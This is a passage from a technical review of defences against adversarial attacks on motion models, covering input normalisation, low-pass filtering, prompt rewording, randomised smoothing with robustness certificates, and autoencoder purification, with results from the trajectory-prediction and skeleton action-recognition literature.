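except at the awkward inputs where the heading rule jumps. The model receives exactly the same numbers as before, so its prediction cannot get worse. The system then applies the reverse rotation and shift to put the prediction back in the room.

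A gradient attack adds a different small change d to each joint and frame. The normalisation N removes only the part of d that moves or turns the whole body, and an attacker who knows this can use the entire perturbation budget on the rest. The attacker can also easily compute gradients through N because it is simple arithmetic.

Duan and colleagues came close to testing normalisation directly. They removed global rotation and translation from two of their three datasets before attacking, and changes of a few millimetres still caused large errors. They did not restore bone lengths afterwards, which is one of the steps above. But a version of their attack that penalised changes in bone length, which this step should weaken less, also did serious damage. Normalisation is worth using because it takes little computation and removes the easiest attacks, but stopping changes of a few millimetres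 requires another defence, such as temporal smoothing.

### Two ways that scaling can help the attacker

Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies changes to features that barely vary in the training data. Suppose an elbow's bend has a standard deviation of 30 degrees, while its rotation about another axis has a standard deviation of only 0.1 degrees because elbows hardly turn that way. If an attacker changes both angles by 1 degree, the scaled bend changes by 0.03 and the other scaled angle by 10. Few if any training examples lie ten standard deviations out, so we have no reason to expect the network to behave sensibly.

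*Structured Multitask Gaussian Processes for Probabilistic Full-Body Human Motion Prediction* (2026) avoids the extreme case by deleting angles that never vary, but an angle with a tiny variance would survive. A defender can delete nearly constant features as well, or set a minimum for the divisor:

scaled value = (value − training mean) / max(training standard deviation, minimum)

With a minimum of 5 degrees, the same 1-degree change becomes 0.2. The model must be trained with this scaling because its weights depend on the units of its input.

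The other trap is to take the statistics from the input itself, which lets one altered frame shift all the others. *Subspace Kernel Learning on Tensor Sequences* (2026), which classifies actions, divides each coordinate by the largest absolute value on that axis anywhere in the sequence. Suppose the largest value is a hand 80 centimetres from the torso, and an attacker moves it to 85 centimetres in a single frame. The scaled value of an unaltered joint at 60 centimetres drops from 0.75 to 0.71, which has the same effect on the model's input as moving that joint by 3.5 centimetres in every frame.

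Multiplying the output by the same maximum would cancel the error if the model's predictions scaled in proportion to its input. Medina and Loh found that their forecasters did not scale accurately in this way, so a defender shouldn't rely on it. Agrawal and colleagues also scale each clip by its own mean and variance, but they do it to blend clips that an animator has chosen, a setting with no attacker. Fixed statistics from the training data are safer for untrusted inputs.

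Setting the origin and heading from the first frame creates a similar dependence. If the shoulders are 36 centimetres apart, moving each by 3 millimetres in opposite directions turns the whole clip by about 1 degree, which displaces a point 3 metres along the path by 5 centimetres. Turning the output back by the same angle should cancel most of an error this small. Taking the median heading over several frames would make the error harder to cause.

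### Prompts that mean the same thing

The same prompt can be worded in many ways, and text-to-motion models can be surprisingly sensitive to the wording. In *SATO*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a test by replacing words in HumanML3D captions with synonyms, such as "human" for "man" and "stooping" for "bending". They changed about a quarter of the words, but the old and new captions were still about 95% similar on average, as measured by a text encoder.

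Every existing model that Chen and colleagues tested did much worse when words in the captions were replaced with synonyms. The Fréchet Inception Distance from real motion rose from 0.141 to 1.754 for T2M-GPT, an autoregressive model, and from 0.544 to 6.283 for MDM, a diffusion model. Human raters judged 76.5% of T2M-GPT's motions correct with the original captions and 41.5% with the synonyms. Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the text encoder, whose attention shifts to different words after a substitution. In many cases, T2M-GPT went wrong at the first piece of motion, and correcting that piece by hand repaired the rest.

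SATO retrains the model to tolerate rewording rather than cleaning the prompt. It trains the model to attend to the same words and make the same predictions after a change of wording, and uses a frozen copy of the original model to keep it from losing accuracy. With SATO, T2M-GPT scored 0.157 on the original captions and 0.155 on the altered ones, and raters judged 75.5% of its motions correct when the captions used synonyms. Training included worst-case changes to the encoded text, but the tests used random synonyms. The results therefore show that SATO copes with ordinary variation in wording, which is easier than coping with an attacker who searches for the worst wording.

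In *T2M Mamba*, Zhan, Xie and colleagues (2026) redesigned the link between text and motion partly to solve the same problem. They tested paraphrases only by generating motions from four small groups of similar sentences and judging the results by eye. They give no stability score, so it is unclear whether the model improves on SATO.

### Tidying prompts before the model reads them

A defender who can't retrain the generator can standardise the prompt instead. Spelling correction, the mildest option, removes typing errors and some of the strange strings that older prompt attacks produced, but the attacker can still use any correctly spelled sentence.

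Paraphrasing is a stronger form of normalisation. *SnapMoGen* (2025) uses a language model to expand each prompt into a detailed description with posture, timing and style. *HY-Motion 1.0* trains its rewriter on pairs of user prompts and real motion-clip captions, then has a larger language model score its outputs. Such a rewriter should turn many wordings into captions like those the generator was trained on, as the synonym problem requires. However, both systems use rewriting to improve quality, and neither paper tests it against an attacker.

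Spelling correction and paraphrasing are unlikely to do much against prompts that are already fluent, like those of ALERT-Motion. Such prompts have no spelling errors to correct. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning, so if a prompt produces a kick because it describes the movements of a kick in roundabout terms, the paraphrase will describe them too, perhaps more clearly. Paraphrasing could break an attack that depends on exact wording. But a black-box attacker scores prompts by the motion that comes back, so the search would favour prompts that still work after paraphrasing.

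Mapping every prompt to a command on a fixed list is much stricter. If a robot accepts 40 commands, the attacker can only choose among 40 inputs to the generator, and the defender can generate and inspect motions for all of them in advance. The attacker may still get the robot to pick the wrong command, so every command on the list has to be acceptable at any time the robot can receive one. This suits a warehouse robot far better than an animation tool, whose users want to be able to ask for anything.

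## Filtering out high frequencies

Normalisation hardly affects changes of a few millimetres, but many of these changes make the motion shake, which is a weakness. A gradient attack moves every number in every frame up or down independently, so a joint can jump one way in one frame and back in the next. Duan and colleagues saw shaking when they animated their altered skeletons. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their adversarial cars kept changing acceleration, which normal cars rarely do.

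Most natural movement is slow compared with the attack. A low-pass filter keeps slow changes and removes fast ones, so it should remove much of the attack and little of the movement. Engineers measure how fast something changes by its frequency, in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). An arm that swings forwards and back once a second moves at 1 Hz. More complicated movements are sums of waves at several frequencies.

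### How slow is real movement?

Biomechanics researchers routinely filter motion-capture recordings to remove noise, and the cutoff frequencies they choose give a rough idea of the frequency range of real movement. For people walking with an artificial leg, *Estimation of Gait Parameters for Transfemoral Amputees Using Lower Limb Kinematics* removed everything above 4 Hz with negligible loss. Faster movements need a higher cutoff. *Effects of loop type and target direction variation on kinematics and kinetics* used 14 Hz for table-tennis strokes. *Digital Filtering of Three-Dimensional Lower Extremity Kinematics* found that 95% of the signal's power in running lay below 10 Hz and 99% below 25 Hz. *Accuracy of Kinovea software in estimating body segment movements during falls* found that even in falls, less than 4% of the energy was above 20 Hz in nearly all recordings.

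These figures are less encouraging for motion models than they look. A recording can only represent frequencies up to half its frame rate. The walking data had 200 frames per second, so it covered frequencies up to 100 Hz, and a 4 Hz cutoff discarded 96% of that range. A motion model that works at 20 frames per second only covers frequencies up to 10 Hz, and running uses most of that range. Any filter strong enough to weaken an attack will therefore also remove some real movement.

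### Three filters

A moving average replaces each frame with the mean of itself and its neighbours. Its effect on a wave depends only on the wave's frequency f, the number of frames averaged N and the frame rate F. The wave keeps its frequency, but its size is multiplied by

gain(f) = | sin(πfN/F) / (N × sin(πf/F)) |

A Gaussian filter averages frames with weights that follow a bell curve, so the nearest frames count most. Its gain falls smoothly as frequency rises.

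A discrete-cosine filter works on the whole clip at once. It rewrites the clip as a sum of cosine waves, sets the waves above a chosen cutoff frequency to zero and adds the rest back together. In a clip of T frames at F frames per second, wave number k has a frequency of kF/(2T) Hz, so 20 frames at 20 frames per second give waves 0.5 Hz apart. The cutoff is sharper than with the other two filters, but the filter can add ripples before and after a sudden movement.

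Suppose a model works at 20 frames per second and a defender applies a five-frame moving average. An attacker adds a wobble to one hand that moves it 2 centimetres to either side. If the wobble has a frequency of 8 Hz, five frames cover exactly two cycles, so the wobble averages to zero. At 1 Hz, the filter's gain is 0.90 and 1.8 centimetres survive, so an attacker who wants the full 2 centimetres only needs to start with 2.2.

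The filter also damages legitimate movement. It removes about 35% of a punch's 2 Hz component, for example, so the model receives a slower, weaker punch. The table shows how much of a wave passes through this filter and through a five-frame Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of one frame.

| Frequency | Moving average | Gaussian filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 90% | 96% |
| 2 Hz | 65% | 83% |
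| 4 Hz | 0% | 47% |
| 6 Hz | 25% | 16% |
| 8 Hz | 0% | 4% |
| 10 Hz | 20% | 2% |

The moving average blocks 4 Hz and 8 Hz completely but lets through a quarter of a 6 Hz wobble, so an attacker who knows the window length can avoid the blocked frequencies. The Gaussian filter has no such leak at high frequencies and distorts the punch less, but it lets through nearly half of a 4 Hz wobble.

The two wobbles also differ greatly in acceleration. A wave of amplitude A and frequency f has a peak acceleration of (2πf)²A, which is about 50 m/s² for the 8 Hz wobble and 0.8 m/s² for the 1 Hz wobble. The average joint acceleration in real HumanML3D motions is about 2.8 m/s². A simple acceleration check would probably catch the wobble the filter removes and miss the one it lets through. Using both defences together adds less protection than one might expect, because both act on high-frequency motion.

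Filtering the newest frame is also difficult. A centred five-frame average needs two later frames, which means waiting a tenth of a second. Averaging the last five frames instead makes the filtered motion lag by the same amount, so a hand moving at 3 m/s appears 30 centimetres behind its real position. A shorter window near the end of the clip avoids the lag but filters the most recent frames less, and Duan and colleagues found that attacks on those frames do the most damage.

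### Smoothing the paths of cars

Zhang and colleagues tested a three-position moving average as a defence for the three trajectory predictors described earlier, using the Apolloscape dataset, which has two positions per second. Their white-box attacker applied the same smoothing at each prediction and computed gradients through it.

They tried smoothing with and without retraining the predictor. When they retrained it, they also augmented the data by adding random changes to half of the training trajectories. Without retraining, they smoothed either every input or only the inputs that a detector flagged. The table gives the average change in prediction error compared with the undefended models.

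| Defence | Error under attack | Error on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing and augmentation in training | −26% | +11% |
| Smoothing every input, no retraining | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing only flagged inputs, no retraining | −12% | +6% |

Smoothing every input without retraining does more harm than good, since most inputs are clean. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 28% increase in error on clean inputs to the mismatch between smoothed inputs and the unsmoothed data the predictors were trained on. Retraining removes this mismatch and doubles the benefit, although some of the benefit comes from augmentation, which alone reduced the error of Trajectron++ under attack by 24%. Smoothing worked well for FQA because it steadies the last two positions, which FQA mainly relies on.

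Even in the best result, most of the error added by the attack remains. Without the defence, the attack multiplied ADE on Apolloscape by about 3.4. If the defence reduced ADE by the same 26% as the average of all six error measures, ADE under attack would still be about 2.5 times its clean level.

The physical limits on the attack may explain why smoothing did not achieve more. For Apolloscape, the limit on sideways jerk was about 3.2 m/s³. A car on a straight road that alternates between left and right at every recorded position reaches that limit when it strays 5 centimetres to either side, calculated by simple differencing. Any sideways deviation close to the full budget of 1 metre has to build up slowly, and a three-position average reduces slow changes much less than rapid ones.

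### Did the attacker try to avoid the detector?

The detector in the last row of the table flags a path if the variance of the car's acceleration over time exceeds a threshold. It caught 88% of adversarial paths and wrongly flagged 27% of clean ones, which is a lot of false alarms if attacks are rare. It still did better than a trained classifier that used the size and direction of the acceleration.

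Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence, but the attacker does not seem to have tried to avoid detection. The attack's objective rewarded only a larger prediction error, not steady acceleration, and the paper describes no attempt to stay below the threshold. The 88% detection rate therefore applies to attackers who do not try to evade the defence. An attacker who added a penalty for varying acceleration would probably be caught less often but increase the prediction error by less.

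One of the paper's case studies shows what such an attack might look like. A car was moving into the victim's lane, but its altered path made the model predict that it would go straight. The victim detected the lane change 2.5 seconds late. Smoothing and augmentation in training did not help. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the altered path being smooth for most of its length.

The same defence worked better against jerkier attacks. In the false lane change described earlier, it reduced the average error to the left from 1.27 to 0.91 metres and the victim's braking from 12 to 6 m/s². It also worked against a car that varied its speed to make the predictor forecast braking.

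### Comparisons with adversarial training

*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tests these defences again on two fully generative motion models, AgentFormer and Social-GAN, which each predict several possible futures. AgentFormer is built on an autoencoder and decodes random points from its latent space into trajectories. Social-GAN learns to generate trajectories that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

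The tests used nuScenes, another urban driving dataset, and scored the best of five sampled futures. Cao and colleagues compared smoothing with their own version of adversarial training, which retrains the predictor on attacked inputs. The table gives ADE in metres for a budget of 1 metre. The "free" attack is limited only by that budget, while the "drivable" attack, taken from Zhang and colleagues, must also stay within the physical limits.

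| Predictor and defence | Clean | Free attack | Drivable attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, undefended | 1.86 | 8.57 | 3.34 |
| AgentFormer, smoothing and augmentation in training | 2.13 | 6.62 | 3.44 |
| AgentFormer, smoothing flagged inputs | 2.03 | 7.59 | 3.29 |
| AgentFormer, adversarial training | 1.95 | 2.86 | 2.21 |
| Social-GAN, undefended | 4.80 | 20.15 | 8.08 |
| Social-GAN, smoothing and augmentation in training | 5.61 | 16.14 | 8.01 |
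| Social-GAN, smoothing flagged inputs | 5.37 | 17.39 | 8.72 |
| Social-GAN, adversarial training | 5.07 | 6.94 | 5.49 |

Smoothing with augmentation reduced the error from the free attack by about a fifth. It had almost no effect on the error from the drivable attack for either predictor, and it still made clean predictions worse. This is consistent with the idea that a filter can remove little from an attack that already obeys physical limits. However, in a smaller version of AgentFormer without map inputs, smoothing with augmentation reduced the error from the drivable attack by 12%.

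Adversarial training worked far better than smoothing in every case and reduced accuracy on clean inputs less. Cao and colleagues do not mention computing their attacks through the smoothing step. If they left it out, smoothing would do even worse against an attacker who accounted for it.

They also connected AgentFormer to a driving planner and found ten cases in which an attack caused the undefended system to crash. The adversarially trained version avoided all ten crashes. In one case they illustrate, the version with smoothing and augmentation still crashed.

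More recently, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise deepfake videos in which a diffusion model has made a person perform somebody else's movements (*Stop My Dancing! Understanding, Detecting and Attributing Motion-Aware Deepfake Videos*). They attacked it by changing each pixel by up to 2% of its range, once with white-box access and once using a substitute model trained on similar data.

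| Defence | Accuracy, white-box attack | Accuracy, substitute-model attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 55.4% |
| Light smoothing | 41.7% | 61.9% |
| Adversarial training | 52.3% | 70.3% |

Smoothing gained only 2.3 percentage points against the white-box attack, compared with 12.9 for adversarial training. Smoothing helped more against the attack from a substitute model, but adversarial training still gained more than twice as much. The smoothing blurred the video frames rather than the movement over time, so these results are indirect evidence about motion filters.

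The gain is small because the classifier looks for faint high-frequency traces that diffusion models leave around a moving body, and smoothing removes some of these traces along with the attack. A motion model that depends on fast details, such as the moment when a foot hits the ground, could have the same problem. However, adversarial training requires access to the model and a lot of computing power, so a filter may be the only option for someone who has bought a finished model.

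### The frequencies of attacks on skeletons

Early results on skeletons were more favourable to filtering. *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* defended two action classifiers with a Gaussian filter over five or seven frames, on the reasoning that neighbouring frames are similar enough to be used to correct each other. Before filtering, the defence made 50 copies of each clip and added random noise to every copy. This is a separate technique, which *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* applies to cars.

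Without the defence, the attack fooled the classifiers almost every time. With it, they correctly classified 40–62% of attacked clips when the attacker would accept any wrong label, and 42–79% when the attacker wanted a particular one. The classifiers' published accuracy on clean clips was 87–95%. But the paper reports no result for the filter alone, and the tests used an attack designed for the undefended classifiers. A fairer test would let the attacker account for the filter.

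How well a filter could do in such a test depends partly on which frequencies the attack changes. Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto (2023), in *Fourier Analysis on Robustness of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured these frequencies for attacks on two action classifiers, using the NTU RGB+D dataset. They split each successful attack into frequencies over time, from slow to fast changes, and over the skeleton, from changes that move neighbouring joints together to changes that move them apart.

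Attacks on ordinarily trained classifiers were spread broadly across the frequencies, so a low-pass filter would remove only part of each attack. Attacks on adversarially trained classifiers were concentrated at lower frequencies, so a filter would remove less. However, adversarially trained classifiers that take the frame-to-frame change in each bone as input stayed vulnerable at high frequencies. Tanaka and colleagues resampled every clip to 64 frames before measuring the attacks, which smooths out some jitter.

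The classifiers also differed in their sensitivity to each frequency, and ordinarily trained ones were most sensitive to slow changes over time, which a low-pass filter keeps. In one test on classifiers that use joint positions, the researchers added random noise at only the slowest or only the fastest frequencies and adjusted its size until one classifier's accuracy fell to about 80%. The fast noise had to be about 2.5 times as large as the slow noise. Removing the fast part of an attack may therefore weaken it less than that part's share of the jitter suggests.

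Filtering should be more useful for classifiers that take velocities as input. Tanaka and colleagues found these classifiers more vulnerable to fast changes, as expected, since velocities magnify jitter. The same may be true of motion generators that use velocities, but nobody seems to have measured it.

Attackers can also leave high frequencies out of their perturbations. The attack in *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2019) penalises the acceleration of each joint. The altered skeletons moved more smoothly than those made without the penalty, and a classifier still labelled drinking as jumping up. The bone-length attack by Tanaka and colleagues doesn't change the timing of a movement, so an arm that is 5% too long in every frame is still 5% too long after averaging.

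### Why the attacker can work around a known filter

Moving averages, Gaussian filters and discrete-cosine filters are all linear, which means that filtering a sum gives the same result as filtering each part and adding the results. If H is the filter, x the clean input and d the attacker's change, then

H(x + d) = Hx + Hd

The model receives the filtered movement plus the filtered attack. An attacker who knows H can include it in the optimisation:

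maximise L(f(Hx + Hd), y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Attacking a model through a linear filter is the same as running the original attack on a slightly longer model. Computing the gradient takes one extra matrix multiplication, so the filter does not make the search noticeably harder. Changes at frequencies where the filter's gain is zero have no effect, so the search will concentrate the perturbation at frequencies where the gain is close to one. A median filter, which takes the middle value instead of the mean, is not linear, but Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the algorithm can approximate it with a filter that has a gradient.

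The filter reduces how many numbers the attacker controls. For a ten-frame history with 66 numbers per frame, a discrete-cosine filter that keeps the three slowest of the ten waves cuts the total from 660 to 198. By Goodfellow and colleagues' argument for linear models, this should weaken the attack considerably if the model responds about equally to all frequencies, but much less if it responds mainly to slow movement, as the action classifiers did. A predictor has to respond to slow movement because most real movement is slow.

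Having fewer numbers to adjust also makes a black-box attack easier. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) restricted a black-box attack on image classifiers to low frequencies and found that it needed far fewer queries. The attack fooled Google's commercial image-recognition service with about 1,000 queries. Slow changes also worked better in Xu and colleagues' black-box attack on target paths.

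Image classifiers also provide the clearest evidence that low-frequency attacks get through filters. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested the four best defences from a 2017 competition. All four cleaned the image before classifying it, one of them with median smoothing. The researchers placed each cleaning step in front of the same adversarially trained classifier. The attacks used only the lowest 18% of the frequency components, and the attacker computed them on the classifier without the cleaning step.

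These attacks succeeded much more often than attacks with no restriction on frequency. Against the winning defence, they succeeded as often as they did with no cleaning. The attacker did not need to know the filter's details, only to guess that the defender would remove high frequencies.

These findings carry over to motion only to a limited extent. Restricting the white-box attack to low frequencies made it weaker against an ordinarily trained image classifier, so a filter in front of such a model can still help somewhat. People could also see the low-frequency changes at the competition's budget. Sharma and colleagues did not find the same advantage on images only 32 pixels wide, which they attribute to the narrow range of frequencies in small images. A history of ten poses has an even narrower range over time.

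A filter is still worth using against jitter from sensors and from attackers who don't know about the filter, preferably alongside a model trained on filtered data. But the defender can't keep lowering the cutoff to block slower attacks. A walking stride takes about a second, so a filter that removed the 1 Hz wobble would also remove much of the walking.

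## Averaging over noisy copies and rebuilding the input

A fixed filter treats every input the same way, so an attacker who knows the filter can design a change that passes through it. Randomised smoothing and purification are harder to plan around. Randomised smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and averages the outputs. Purification replaces the input with a reconstruction from a generative model trained on clean data. Both methods need more computation than a filter. They also suit poses and positions better than prompts, because a word can't be changed by a small amount of random noise.

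### How randomised smoothing works

Let f be the original model, x the input and e a set of random numbers, one for each input number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed model g returns the average output over all possible noise:

g(x) = E[f(x + e)], where e ~ N(0, σ²I)

Nobody can calculate this average exactly for a neural network, so a defender draws N sets of noise and uses

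g_N(x) = (f(x + e₁) + f(x + e₂) + … + f(x + e_N)) / N

An attacker uses gradients to find a direction in which f changes steeply. Changing x by d moves every noisy copy by d. If d is short compared with σ, the copies have almost the same distribution as before, so the average includes nearly the same outputs. The defender can average this way without retraining f or knowing its parameters.

"Short" refers to the total length of d, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This length grows with the number of entries changed, so smoothing is harder for whole-body motion than for cars. Changing each of the 660 numbers in a ten-frame pose history by 3 millimetres, the size of Duan and colleagues' smallest attack, gives a total length of 3 × √660, or about 77 millimetres. The same change to each number in a 12-number car history gives about 10 millimetres, so the pose history needs over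 seven times as much noise for the same overlap.

### What a certificate promises

Smoothing can come with a certificate, a proof that no input change below a certain size can push the output out of a chosen region. Most certificates apply to classifiers, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) derives one for models with continuous outputs.

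The user first chooses an acceptable region around the model's output, for example everything within half a metre. The method then runs the model on noisy copies, counts how many outputs land in the region and calculates a cautious lower limit, p, on the probability of landing there. For any change with a total length of up to R, a single noisy run will still land in the region with a probability of at least P, where

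R = σ × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P))

and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 25 centimetres, p = 95% and P = 80%, R is 20 centimetres.

Averaging several runs should improve on a single run, but one extreme output can shift a plain average by any amount. If each run has a 90% chance of landing in the acceptable region and the defender averages 50 runs, all 50 land there only 0.5% of the time. When outputs can be arbitrarily large, an acceptable average is guaranteed only in that case. Miri Rekavandi and colleagues therefore discard a share of the highest and lowest outputs before averaging. Discarding 20% at each end raises the guaranteed probability of an acceptable average to 99%.

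The certificate guarantees only that the prediction will stay close to the one made on the clean input, even if that prediction was wrong. It also limits the total length of the change to the input, whereas most attacks in the motion literature limit the change to each number. Dividing R by the square root of how many numbers the input contains converts the first limit into the second. A radius of 20 centimetres then allows 5.8 centimetres per number for a 12-number car history, but only 8 millimetres for a 660-number pose history. Because the method checks each output coordinate separately, it cannot rule out an impossible pose whose coordinates are each acceptable.

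Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, raise another objection. Earlier certificates for continuous outputs centre the acceptable region on the original model's prediction, although the system actually uses the smoothed one. Their certificate is centred on the smoothed prediction, and its simplest version needs only the variance C of the model's outputs under noise:

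R = σ × √ln(1 + t²/C)

Here t is the largest acceptable shift in the output. With σ = 25 centimetres and t = 50 centimetres, R is 21 centimetres if the standard deviation of the outputs is 50 centimetres, and 12 centimetres if it is 1 metre. A model whose predictions scatter widely under noise therefore gets a weaker guarantee. Zhang and Frank obtained larger radii by also measuring how steeply the smoothed output changes, but they tested this on a model that outputs a single number, the estimated rotation of a handwritten digit.

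### When the average is not a possible motion

Averaging plausible motions can produce an implausible one. If a predictor gives a car equal chances of passing a traffic island on the left and on the right, the average of the two paths goes straight through the island. In full-body motion, if a 25-centimetre forearm points forwards in one output and sideways in another, averaging the two wrist positions shortens the forearm to 18 centimetres. Averaging two walks that start on different feet cancels much of the leg movement, so the character glides.

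A defender can avoid this by choosing one of the outputs instead of blending them. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the predicted paths into groups and represents each group by its medoid, the predicted path with the smallest total distance to the others. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) smooths each of the model's alternative futures separately. This works if each numbered future, such as the third, always represents the same kind of behaviour. Samples from a diffusion model have no such fixed order. Reusing one random seed for every noisy copy should keep the outputs closer together, but it can't guarantee that they all describe the same action.

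### Certificates for pedestrian predictors

Bahari and colleagues smoothed four models that predict a pedestrian's next 12 positions from the past nine. They ran each model on 100 noisy copies of the input and compared the mean of the predictions with the median, the middle value of each coordinate. The median gave considerably tighter guarantees, probably because it ignores outliers.

To calculate the guarantee for the median, the defender only has to sort the noisy outputs and read off two values. If the certified radius is half of σ, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles, and no allowed change to the input can move the median outside that range.

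Smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly. For EqMotion, the most accurate of the four models, the final displacement error (the distance between the predicted and true positions at the last step) rose from 1.12 to 1.14 metres. The guaranteed worst-case error was 2.07 metres for input changes with a total length of up to 10 centimetres.

On a smaller set of examples, Bahari and colleagues attacked the original EqMotion within the same limit and raised its error from 1.12 to 1.73 metres. The guaranteed worst case for the smoothed version was higher, at 1.87 metres. However, the guarantee covers every attack within the limit, and a stronger one might push the original model's error well beyond 1.73 metres. Smoothing therefore gives the defender a known upper bound on the error, but it may not reduce the error in practice.

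The certified radius of 10 centimetres is also small. A pedestrian who walks 20 centimetres to one side at all nine positions changes the input by a Euclidean distance of 60 centimetres, six times that radius.

*TrajRS* reports larger radii. For one pedestrian in a standard dataset, it certified that almost all the futures predicted by Trajectron++ would stay within an average of 2 metres of the true path, for input changes of up to 73 centimetres in total length. It could not certify AgentFormer, which makes more varied predictions, at that threshold, and at 3 metres it certified AgentFormer only for changes of up to 25 centimetres. These certificates limit the distance from the true future path, which a car on the road does not yet know. They are therefore useful for comparing predictors before deployment, whereas the bounds from Bahari and colleagues can be calculated while the system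 is running.

The extra computation is modest for small predictors. EqMotion took 0.07 seconds per prediction on a consumer graphics card and 0.1 seconds with 100 noisy copies processed in parallel. A text-and-keyframe model with a billion parameters would fill the card's memory with far fewer copies.

### Noise on positions or on controls

Certificates describe the worst case, so they are a poor guide to how smoothing performs against a realistic attack. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, by Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, measures this for cars. They smoothed two predictors, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, on two datasets, L-GAP and rounD. L-GAP comes from a driving simulator, and its attacker turns left across the path of an oncoming vehicle. rounD records real traffic on German roundabouts, and its attacker tries to enter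 in front of the victim. The white-box attack changes the car's controls, so the altered path stays drivable, and the attack has a budget of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre.

The defence averages over 20 noisy copies, adding noise either to the recorded positions or to control inputs such as acceleration. Position noise moves each position independently, which gives a jagged path that no car could drive. After adding control noise, the defence recalculates the positions from the changed inputs, so the path is smoother and more realistic. The researchers scaled the control noise to displace the car by roughly as much as the position noise did. On rounD, they also tried retraining the predictors on noisy inputs.

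The table gives ADE in metres on rounD, with 0.25 metres of noise and an attack budget of 0.25 metres.

| Smoothing | Trajectron++, clean | Trajectron++, attacked | ADAPT, clean | ADAPT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.116 | 4.989 | 0.537 | 0.655 |
| Position noise, test only | 0.341 | 1.405 | 1.504 | 1.582 |
| Control noise, test only | 0.533 | 2.822 | 0.494 | 0.541 |
| Position noise, training and test | 0.300 | 1.171 | 1.174 | 1.185 |
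| Control noise, training and test | 0.376 | 0.487 | 0.647 | 0.669 |

Without smoothing, the attack multiplied the error of Trajectron++ by 43. Adding position noise only at test time removed 72% of the error under attack, and adding control noise in both training and testing removed 90%. ADAPT was much less vulnerable without smoothing, and position noise harmed its predictions far more than the attack did. A defender therefore has to test both kinds of noise on the predictor they want to protect.

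The paper's abstract says that smoothing improves robustness "without compromising accuracy in non-adversarial settings", but smoothing made Trajectron++ less accurate on rounD. On clean inputs, even the best smoothed version had more than twice the original error, and the version most robust to the attack had more than three times. The results section acknowledges this exception, but the conclusion still describes the loss of accuracy as marginal at most.

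With control noise in training and testing, smoothing adds 0.26 metres of error to every clean input and removes 4.5 metres from every attacked one. It therefore lowers average error only if attackers alter more than about 5% of inputs, which seems unlikely for ordinary traffic. A defender might still use it, because a single error of 5 metres can cause a crash, while many errors of 0.4 metres may cause none.

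On L-GAP, the best settings for each predictor left clean accuracy almost unchanged, but the benefits varied widely. For Trajectron++, position noise reduced the error under attack by only 1–4%. For ADAPT, control noise halved the error under the largest attack, from 2.952 to 1.428 metres. More noise usually made the results worse. With 1 metre of control noise at test time, the error of Trajectron++ under the smallest attack on rounD rose from 4.989 to 10.604 metres, so the noise added more error than the attack did.

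Some of the improvement may also come from averaging itself rather than from resistance to the attack. The average of several predictions is never farther from the true position than the predictions are on average. Averaging random predictions therefore tends to reduce ADE even without an attack, which may explain why ADAPT became slightly more accurate on clean inputs from rounD.

### Signs that the attack ignored the smoothing

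The paper does not say whether the attacker computed gradients through the smoothed predictor or only through the original one. Some of the results suggest that it was only the original. An attacker trying to maximise the smoothed predictor's error can always leave the input unchanged, so the error under attack should never be lower than the error on clean inputs. A larger budget should not reduce the error either, since it allows every change that a smaller budget does.

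With 1 metre of position noise on L-GAP, ADAPT's error fell from 6.576 metres on clean inputs to 6.210, 5.996 and 5.716 metres as the attack budget grew. This steady 13% decline looks more like the result of an attack designed for a different model than of chance or a poor search, either of which could explain a smaller drop.

The 90% reduction on rounD is therefore evidence of protection against attackers who don't know about the smoothing. An attacker who does know can average the gradient over many noisy copies, which takes about 20 times as much computation with 20 copies. Until somebody runs that attack, the benefit against an informed attacker is unknown.

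Bahari and colleagues attacked their smoothed predictor directly. In the example they show, a gradient attack moved the original model's prediction by more than 2 metres but could not push the smoothed prediction outside its certified bounds. This is expected if the certificate is valid, and the bounds were wide.

### An early version for skeletons

*Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2020) combined noise with Gaussian filtering in an early use of randomised smoothing on human movement. It also calculated certificates for one action classifier, HCN, using 1,000 noisy copies of each clip. The Gaussian filter does not affect the certificate, because any fixed processing after the noise counts as part of the model.

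About half of the clips kept their correct label for every change with a total length of up to 0.5, in the units of the joint coordinates. The paper's own attacks on HCN averaged about 0.3 when any wrong label counted as success, so the certificate rules out attacks of that size on those clips, even by an attacker who knows the defence. The other half of the clips had no such protection, and smoothing lowered accuracy on clean clips by 10–20%. A later attack that keeps the altered movement natural got past smoothing on action classifiers, as described in the section about on-manifold inputs.

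### Rebuilding a motion with an autoencoder

Smoothing adds noise without regard to what movement looks like. Purification uses a learned model of movement to decide what to keep. The simplest version needs an autoencoder trained on clean motion, and works as follows:

1. Normalise the input in the same way as the autoencoder's training data.
2. Encode the input as a latent code.
3. Decode the code into a full motion.
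4. Undo the normalisation and pass the rebuilt motion to the generator.

The autoencoder's code is too short to record every detail, so by training on clean motion it learns to keep the details that real movements share and drop others. MagNet, a 2017 defence for image classifiers, cleaned images this way. Defense-GAN (2018) replaced the encoder with a search through an image generator's latent space for the code whose image best matched the input, then gave that image to the classifier.

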